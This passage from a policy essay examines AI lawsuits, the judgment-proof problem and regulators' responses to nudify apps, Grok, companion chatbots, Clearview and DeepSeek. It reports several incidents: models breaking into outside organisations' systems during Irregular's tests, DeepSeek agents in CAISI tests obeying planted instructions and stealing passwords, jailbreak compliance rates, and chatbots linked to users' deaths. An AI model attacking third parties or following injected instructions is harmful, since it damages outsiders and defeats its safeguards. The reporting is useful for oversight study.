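|---|---|---|
| Award if the plaintiff wins | $20 million | $20 million |
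| Most the plaintiff could collect | $20 million | $2 million |
| Expected payment at a 30% chance | $6 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of the case | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected gain | $4.5 million | −$0.9 million |

Suing the start-up makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 75%, compared with 7.5% for the rich company. If the start-up spends $1 million on lawyers, the plaintiff would lose money even if certain to win. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so a victim of the start-up may not find one willing to take the case.

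Plaintiffs who sue the same company can also share costs. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a California court combined one suit over a death with a dozen others against OpenAI. Suppose $1 million of the $1.5 million pays for finding out how the company builds and tests its models. If thirteen families split that $1 million, each pays about $580,000 in total. They could share little of the cost of finding this out if each were suing a different start-up.

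OpenAI attracts so many suits partly because of its wealth, and probably also because it has so many users. The company says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. With that many users, it would probably face more claims than a small rival even if plaintiffs didn't care about money. People have also linked deaths to chatbots from small companies, such as the companion app Chai.

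### What lawsuits have brought to light

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on millions of its articles. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the Times and other news publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample, with users' identifying details removed, because unrelated conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Neither a reporter's request nor a senator's letter could have forced OpenAI to hand over these conversations.

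The case also produced internal messages. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". But the public learned of this only in September 2026, almost three years after the suit began.

The publishers and OpenAI still disagree about whether the company has complied with discovery. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies breaking the order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for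 a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Bartz v. Anthropic had much larger consequences. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could lawfully train on books it had bought but not build a permanent library of pirated ones. He used evidence from discovery to describe how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, whereas a start-up with $2 million could have paid only $4 a book. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

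Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made a lot of private material public but did not force the company to change. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The evidence included hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, and the personal diaries of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). The trial revealed that OpenAI had considered raising money through cryptocurrency and that a former board member, Shivon Zilis, had kept Musk informed about the company after he left.

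In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jurors did not decide whether his accusations were true, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explains. Musk said he would appeal. Most of the revelations concerned money and control, because discovery covers only what is relevant to the plaintiff's claims. Outsiders may learn little from a copyright or charity case about whether a model is dangerous.

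Lawsuits over deaths are more directly about safety. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, a much richer company that had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. A judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, so the evidence will not be heard at a public trial.

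Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Orlins in *Objection*, a public defender's newsletter, his parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The complaint opened the case, so the family had these figures before discovery began.

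OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and blames his misuse of it. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company has submitted more of his conversations to the court under seal. Thubron also credits the lawsuit with several changes, including a ban on ChatGPT discussing suicide with under-18s. The Senate hearing and FTC order of September 2025 may also have contributed to these changes.

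Other families have continued to sue. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three suits filed in October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old. Another suit that month concerns Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, who died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her medication. Her parents' lawyers cite OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, under which users can't override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but guidance on medical advice has lower priority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and should have set one here. They would have had less evidence for this argument if OpenAI had not published its rulebook.

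In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, while official inquiries were under way elsewhere. The state's claims include negligence, unfair trade practices and product liability, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). Florida cites, among other incidents, a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Investigators say the suspect asked ChatGPT about weapons and where on campus he could kill the most people. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage him.

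The state also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If the case reaches discovery, Florida could demand those warnings. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction that would block ChatGPT's development and restrict the company (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

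A state can sue without expecting to make a profit, so Florida could have pursued a company with no money. But Attorney General James Uthmeier also wants OpenAI to pay by "opening up their checkbook".

### The judgment-proof problem

A company too poor to pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. Its victims may get little or nothing, and it has less reason to prevent the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000, so they may take too few precautions or start a risky activity that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

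Suppose that each of the two companies in the table has a 5% chance of causing the $20 million injury, and that $90,000 of safety work would cut the chance to 1%. The rich company expects to save 4% of $20 million, or $800,000, so it does the work. The start-up can lose only its $2 million, so it expects to save only $80,000 and skips the work, even though the benefit to everyone is almost nine times the cost.

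This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing. The start-up would then do the work, because spending $90,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000 (5% of $2 million). If it had only $1.5 million, its expected loss would be $75,000 and it would skip the work under either rule. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule leads some companies to take proper care when strict liability would not, but that the poorest take too little care under both.

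One remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that can check companies' precautions will charge careful ones less, which restores the reason to be careful and adds another outside watcher. If the insurer can't check, full insurance may leave a company less careful than before, because the company no longer risks even its own small assets. Insurers of AI start-ups, like officials, would need a long time to understand each company.

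Governments could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate. It would also make the AI field more concentrated. A third remedy is to hold a richer company liable for a poorer one it can control. Garcia attempted something similar by suing Google.

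### Whether liability moves risky work to small firms

Large companies might respond to lawsuits by handing their most dangerous work to companies that can't pay. In 1973 Allied Chemical gave production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned by two of its former employees. Alberini and Austin recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999) that pesticide dust covered the plant's floor and its emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined the small company $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 and never paid.

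Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the US economy. They studied hazards such as carcinogens, where workers fall ill many years after exposure. A small company can do the dangerous work, pay its profits to its owners and close before anyone sues. They used regression analysis to study how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, a period that included major changes in liability rules. They link those changes to substantial shifts in how many small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that large firms were shedding dangerous work to protect their assets.

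The number of new small firms is only indirect evidence that large companies gave them the dangerous work, since small firms may enter an industry for other reasons when liability rises. Alberini and Austin tested the idea differently, using chemical spills reported in each state between 1987 and 1995. Over those years the number of states with strict liability for polluters rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt it, so simple comparisons made the policy look useless or harmful. Once the researchers allowed for this, strict liability appeared to make spills less severe. They also found signs that risky production was moving to smaller firms. Strict liability thus seems to have reduced harm overall, even though some companies avoided it.

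In *Liability and Organizational Choice*, Brooks (2002) found that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill increased their potential liability. Brooks argues that a contractor with no assets to lose takes less care, which can create more liability than the hiring company avoids. A large company may therefore keep dangerous work in-house if courts can make it pay for a contractor's mistakes.

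None of these studies concerns AI, and the one by Ringleb and Wiggins depends on injuries taking a long time to appear, which many AI injuries don't. A chatbot maker has less time to dissolve itself when a death follows within months. Still, a large developer could leave the riskiest products to small companies that build on its models, much as some lending moved away from large banks when rules on them tightened. In a field made up mostly of small companies, companies that can't pay would be doing much of the risky work from the start.

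### What lawsuits miss

Plaintiffs often learn more through discovery than the public learns from the lawsuit. The publishers' lawyers can examine 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but a protective order limits how they can use them. Settlements can keep evidence out of public view permanently, and rich companies can afford to offer larger ones.

Rich companies can also spend more on their defence, which can make suing them unprofitable. If lawyers for the large company in the table reduce the plaintiff's chance of winning from 30% to 10%, the plaintiff's expected gain falls from $4.5 million to $0.5 million. If they also double the plaintiff's costs, the plaintiff can expect to lose $1 million. Political support can also help a company. In September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI against the New York Times, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright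 lawsuit* (2026).

A lawsuit usually requires a plaintiff who has already been harmed. If a laboratory runs a 1% risk of a disaster each year, in most years nobody has an injury to sue over. Small harms spread across millions of people may also go unlitigated unless a state sues or the victims bring a class action.

Even the largest AI companies would be judgment-proof after a big enough disaster. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, a $500 billion AI company could pay at most a tenth of the damage if it caused $5 trillion in harm.

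## Harms from little-known firms

The third premise is that outsiders examine little-known firms late, usually after harm. To test it, the table pairs companies whose products caused similar harm but which differed in fame, with the less famous one first. Consequences include a company's own decision to stop or restrict the activity. The brackets show the time from the start of the activity to the first public evidence, and from that evidence to official action and to consequences.

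| Company or product | Activity began | First public evidence | First known official action | First known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nudify" apps | June 2019 | June 2019 (days) | October 2020, Italian inquiry into Telegram (16 months) | By June 2025, closures and a payment after San Francisco sued (up to 6 years) |
| Grok | Late December 2025 | Late December 2025 (days) | 2 January 2026, Indian notice and French inquiry (about a week) | 8 January 2026, image-making limited to paying users (about two weeks) |
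| Chai | 2021 | March 2023 (about 2 years) | August 2025, attorneys general's letter (29 months) | None known |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | October 2024 (25 months) | December 2024, Texas inquiry (2 months) | November 2025, under-18s barred from open-ended chats (13 months) |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | August 2025 (33 months) | September 2025, FTC order (about two weeks) | September 2025, parental controls (1 month) |
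| Clearview AI | Early 2019 | January 2020 (11 months) | January 2020, New Jersey tells police to stop using it (6 days) | The same order (6 days) |
| Amazon | November 2016 | May 2018 (18 months) | May 2018, letters from members of Congress (days) | June 2020, pause in sales to police (25 months) |

The little-known firms in the table did not take longer to come to light than the prominent ones. Reporters exposed the first well-known nudify app within days, and Chai's product had been on the market for less time when a newspaper linked it to a death than Character.AI or ChatGPT had been when they were linked to deaths. After the exposure, officials did little about nudify apps or Chai for a long time, but they acted against Clearview within a week.

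### Sexual deepfakes

Nudify apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Samantha Cole of Vice exposed one called DeepNude in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it the next day, but copies soon spread, so the table covers nudify apps in general. In October 2020, Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry into Telegram, the messaging service where a similar tool was running. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, more than five years after Cole's article.

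In September 2023, 24 million people visited ‘nudify’ sites, according to a count by the research company Graphika reported in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites that together averaged 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Graphika counted only 34 providers, so part of the increase may come from a wider search.

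xAI's Grok chatbot caused similar harm much more suddenly. It has its own account on Elon Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph. X added a button for editing images just before Christmas 2025, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. In the nine days from 31 December, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over 3 million in eleven days, including about 23,000 images of children.

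Officials responded quickly. India sent X a formal notice on 2 January, according to ThePrint, and French prosecutors confirmed an investigation the same day. The British regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation on 5 January, and Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) had listed reactions in eleven jurisdictions by 16 January. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample, news coverage of sexual deepfakes rose from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January.

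Nudify sites may produce as many sexualised images as Grok did, though no outsider knows their output. At the campaign group's estimated rate, Grok would have made about 8 million sexualised images in a 30-day month. The nudify sites would match that if one in five of their monthly visitors made a single image, and they operate all year. This is only a rough guide, because the visitor total counts people twice if they use two sites, and the Grok estimates include pictures of people in swimwear. Conger and colleagues instead compare Grok's output with the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes, one of the largest deepfake forums, held at its peak in 2023. That comparison makes Grok look far more damaging, but it is a weaker one because MrDeepFakes was a library of finished videos, while Grok and the nudify sites generate images.

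The more important difference may be that Grok posted its images in public, where researchers could sample and count them, whereas a nudify site sends its images only to the customer. Grok also had an app and a website where people could make images privately. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but Conger and colleagues found that this did not apply to the app or website. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that the company was still adding restrictions to the separate Grok service in October. The company was equally famous in both cases, so fame can't explain why restricting the private service took months longer.

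The quick action against X has also not produced a quick verdict. Ofcom can fine a company the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by 14 October it had dropped part of its case against X, after the company fixed a flaw in its age checks, and had issued no provisional finding on the rest. In December, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still described the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. Ofcom had already fined a little-known company, the operator of one nudify site, £50,000 in November 2025.

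That fine was an exception. British law has required robust age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025. In April 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 163 of the 181 sites it examined were accessible from the United Kingdom. Only two of those verified users' ages, while 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults and 100 had no age check. X corrected its age checks as soon as Ofcom pointed out the flaw, but Ofcom would have to find and pursue the operators of more than 160 sites one at a time.

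Press attention hasn't driven the nudify sites out of business either. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* credits five other outlets, including Wired and the Guardian, with earlier reporting on the trade. Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that one of the sites journalists mention most often received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year. Many operators hide behind foreign companies and take payment through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes them hard to fine or cut off.

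But the sites depend on much better-known companies. Of 85 that Indicator examined, 62 appeared to use hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 53 let customers sign in through Google. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that MrDeepFakes closed for good in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same searches found none. Officials can therefore reach many obscure sites at once by pressing a few famous suppliers, though this does not reach people who make such images on their own computers with open-weight models.

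The reaction to Grok has also led to rules for the whole industry. EU governments and the European Parliament responded by banning nudify systems from 2 December 2026, and Antena 3 reports that the Commission told Google, Apple and Meta to check their services for banned apps. In April, Britain made it a crime to supply nudify tools, but it had announced the plan before the Grok story broke.

### Companion chatbots

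In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai, an app made by a small American company. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. Chai's founders said they had added a feature that offered help to users who mentioned suicide, but reporters at Vice tested the app and still got dangerous answers. A Belgian minister called the case a serious precedent. No regulator is known to have opened a formal case against Chai, and even the attorneys general's letter came 29 months after La Libre's report.

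Officials moved faster when lawsuits over teenagers' deaths named Character.AI and OpenAI. Texas opened an inquiry into Character.AI within two months of the first suit, and the FTC issued its orders about two weeks after the Raine family sued OpenAI.

The delays get shorter as the companies get larger. Chai had about 5 million users when the Belgian case became public, Character.AI had about 20 million a month when Megan Garcia sued, and ChatGPT had about 700 million a week by August 2025. But the delays also get shorter with time. In early 2023, few officials had thought about people becoming attached to chatbots. By 2025, officials had heard parents testify about it. The Belgian victim was also an adult, while the American cases involved children, who are protected by more laws. The delay for Chai might have been shorter if its case had come to light two years later and involved a teenager.

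A regulator that already has suitable powers can act early against a little-known company. In February 2023, a month before the Belgian story, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italians' personal data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and did not wait for a death. In 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million. Replika was better known than Chai but much less so than ChatGPT, so Chai may have escaped similar action as much because of where its users lived and what the local regulator considered its job as because it was obscure.

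### Face recognition

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from websites and social networks so that customers could identify a stranger from a picture. Police forces began paying for the service in early 2019, and the company told almost nobody else about it. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times exposed the company on 18 January 2020, after a researcher's public-records request turned up a document about it. Clearview told her that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. Six days after the article, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using it.

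Amazon's service took longer to attract criticism and to face consequences. Amazon launched its face-recognition software in November 2016. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records showing that police were using it, and members of Congress wrote to the company within days. But Amazon did not pause sales to police until 10 June 2020. IBM had announced two days earlier that it was leaving the business, and the day after Amazon's pause Microsoft said it would not sell to police without a federal law. All three announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so they can't have been a response to the ACLU's records alone. Years of criticism, including the audit of how accurately such software classified faces, also contributed.

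If Clearview's secret period is counted from 2017, when its founders were already developing the technology, the company went unnoticed for about two and a half years, a year longer than Amazon. The comparison is also imperfect because Clearview did something more provocative. It had put much of the public into a database without asking, while Amazon let police search their own collections of photographs, such as mugshots.

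Still, the Clearview case counts against the idea that officials ignore a company because the public hasn't heard of it. One article made Clearview famous. Reporters had a document and a story that readers could understand at once, and officials could easily influence one group of Clearview's customers, their own police forces. A nudify site's customers are anonymous, so officials have nobody to give orders to.

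Clearview stayed in business anyway. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. The company has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch authority complained that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and said it was looking into holding the directors personally responsible. In the United States, Clearview couldn't afford to settle a class action in cash, as Amazon could have, so in March 2025 a judge approved a deal that gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company. They will therefore gain more if the company does well.

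### A small supplier to famous companies

Outsiders can also overlook a company because its work reaches the public under other companies' names. Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. For some of these tests, developers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it could do. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet during tests with Irregular and broke into other organisations' systems.

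Irregular's clients blamed a "misconfiguration" in its test environment. In one scenario, the company had invented a target business whose name happened to match a real website's address. *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cause of the Meta incident. Irregular said in a statement that the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no problems remained open. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had since cut off internet access for every model it tests and would restore it only once it had a new way to contain them.

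Most of the attention went to Irregular's clients. The Information first reported the Meta story in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Reuters followed with a report that CTV News published as *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, and Paganini covered the story for the trade press. All three headlines mention Meta but not Irregular. The OECD's incident monitor mentions Irregular in its summary, but its title, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access by Major AI Models* (2026), refers to the developers' models. Irregular also does not appear in any of the main official actions since 2023, several of which concerned incidents of this kind.

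Readers want to know about a company they recognise, and Meta was responsible for choosing its contractor. But several developers had relied on the same contractor, Irregular, and a reader who saw only the headlines would think they had made separate mistakes. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during such tests is a matter of "basic control measures". One outside check of Irregular's test environment could have protected three of the world's best-known AI developers.

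Irregular was little known, but it came under scrutiny soon after its clients were in the news. By 7 August, two days after the Meta story broke, it had explained itself publicly and reportedly changed its practice. If its clients had been unknown start-ups, they would have had less reason to disclose the break-ins, and fewer reporters would have asked which contractor ran the tests.

### Fame, size and the cases nobody knows about

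Officials may have acted quickly on Grok because X is large, regardless of its fame. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, attributes the political pressure on Ofcom to the nature of the offence and the scale of X's platform. An official who wants to protect as many people as possible should start with the company that can harm the most people. On that view, the slow response to Chai was sensible.

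The nudify trade suggests that officials respond to the size of each company more than to the total harm. If one company ran the trade, its 40 million monthly visitors would make it a major internet service. Instead, its 181 sites average about 220,000 visitors each, though the busiest had more than 9 million. An official might reasonably consider each site too small to act on, even though the total harm is large. This supports the case for concentration whether officials look for fame or size, since either leads them to neglect a harm divided among many companies. However, the trade may be less divided than it appears. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that small groups of connected operators often run many of these sites, so a regulator who traced the owners would have fewer targets than the list of sites suggests.

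The fame of the victims also affects how much scrutiny a firm gets. The people in Grok's images included Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Swedish political leaders publicly condemned the images. Most victims can't get that response. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from the message board 4chan and found that 55.8% of the people targeted were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Those studies looked at different sites, so the true change may be smaller. Private people may never learn that such images of them exist, in which case they can't report them.

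The table omits harms that nobody has detected, which makes little-known companies look easier to catch than they are. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance each year of exposing a harmful product at a famous company and a 5% chance at an obscure one. The average wait would be 2 years at the famous company and 20 at the obscure one. But a researcher looking back after three years would see only the cases already exposed, where the average delay is about 1.6 years for famous companies and 2.0 for obscure ones. The delays would look similar, but the researcher would have missed about 12% of the harmful products at famous companies and 86% of those at obscure ones.

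These percentages are invented, but the problem applies to every obscure company in the table. DeepNude, Chai and Clearview are there because a reporter found them, and they may have been unusually easy to find. So the table can't show that outsiders discover harm at little-known companies as quickly as at famous ones. It is better evidence of how officials respond once they know of both companies.

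The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for missing cases by searching for nudify sites with ordinary search terms. It found 181 and warns that the true scale of the trade is probably much larger. This kind of search works for products that have to advertise to the public, but it would not have found Clearview, which sold quietly to police, or a laboratory whose dangerous model had no customers.

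## DeepSeek before and after January 2025

Famous and obscure companies usually differ in more than fame, which makes it hard to tell what attracts scrutiny. The Chinese developer DeepSeek allows a cleaner comparison because it went from obscure to famous in about a week while its owner, staff and methods stayed the same. If capability attracts scrutiny, outsiders should have started examining DeepSeek once its models were good, but if fame does, they should have started only after the public had heard of it.

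### An obscure company with good models

Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. In May 2024 the company released V2, an open-weight model so cheap to use that larger Chinese competitors cut their prices. V3, also open-weight, followed on 26 December. In DeepSeek's own tests it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the company put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million.

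The Financial Times profiled DeepSeek in June 2024, and specialist newsletters such as ChinaTalk followed it, but no Western government is known to have banned, investigated or formally tested a DeepSeek model before 2025. Officials did pay some attention to Chinese AI. In mid-January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), another company few Americans had heard of, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military.

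### The reaction to R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, a record according to Computerworld's *DeepSeek latest news and insights*.

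| Date in 2025 | Event | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | The US Navy tells its members not to use DeepSeek | The model's origin and use |
| 27 January | President Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" | American competitiveness |
| 29 January | The security company Wiz reports an unprotected DeepSeek database containing users' chats | Security |
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy |
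| 31 January | Cisco reports that R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests in a test | Weak safeguards |
| Early February | Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries restrict DeepSeek on government devices | Data leaks |
| 7 February | Two members of Congress introduce a bill to ban it from federal devices | National security |
| 15 February | South Korea's privacy regulator has new downloads of the app suspended | Privacy |
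| 16 April | The House China committee accuses DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and copying American models | National security |
| 30 September | CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, publishes an evaluation | Capability, security and censorship |

V3 had drawn no comparable reaction, although DeepSeek had published the model's test results and low training cost a month before the crash. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), on Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, called the pace of the official response remarkable.

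### Four possible causes

R1 was a real advance on V3, which explains some of the timing. But another Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day and also claimed to match o1 on several tests, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The two releases did differ, though, because Moonshot kept its weights private.

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, is a second test. It was much more capable than R1, but the reaction was muted, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. He thinks R1 caused alarm because China seemed to be catching up, whereas V4 gave no sign that the gap was shrinking. On his account, people respond to how capable a model is relative to the best American models.

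The number of people using the app fits the official response better. Banning an app from government devices protects information employees might type into it, so a ban becomes urgent once employees are likely to use it. Model downloads seem to matter less. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world, but governments have not responded with a similar wave of bans.

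The Navy's warning came three days before Nvidia's fall, so the fall can't have caused it. The fall probably did bring in politicians and general reporters, many of whom wanted to know how America could stay ahead rather than whether R1 was dangerous. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, compared the moment to 1957, the year of Sputnik, and in testimony to a House committee she asked for investment in research.

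Chinese ownership explains why officials treated DeepSeek as a security threat and why weak safeguards alone did not lead to bans on American models. In the Cisco test, Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% of the harmful requests, nearly as many as R1. But Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese too, so ownership can't explain why officials singled out DeepSeek. Most likely, officials were suspicious of all four Chinese companies because of their ownership, and dealt with DeepSeek first because its app was popular.

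### What CAISI tested

Most of the early bans concerned where the app sent its data, whereas CAISI examined the models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

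The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI gave DeepSeek's models control of simulated computer systems and planted instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

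The evaluation included no other Chinese developer, so it can't show whether DeepSeek was less secure than Alibaba or Moonshot. The propaganda test covered only one government's narratives. CAISI's assignment was also political. Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". These are good reasons to distrust the framing, but they don't explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%.

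CAISI used a stronger method for V4 Pro, the larger version of V4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. CAISI also used two tests whose questions were not public. In one of them, PortBench, models must rewrite software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

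V4 Pro looked about as capable in DeepSeek's own tests as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An office interested only in flattering American companies would have had little reason to publish that result.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips and didn't need DeepSeek's permission. Testers can likewise examine an obscure company's open-weight model without negotiating access, although they can't examine how it was trained. Open weights therefore remove some of the advantage of watching a few famous firms.

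### The less famous Chinese developers

Officials have examined other Chinese models, though with less publicity. CAISI has rated Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example. Digital Today reported that it scored about 200 points below DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, that means V4 Pro had about three times the odds of solving a given task. Capability may therefore explain some of the extra interest in DeepSeek.

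It explains the difference from Zhipu less well. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed similarly on cyber tasks. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. But the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove only DeepSeek's products, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out.

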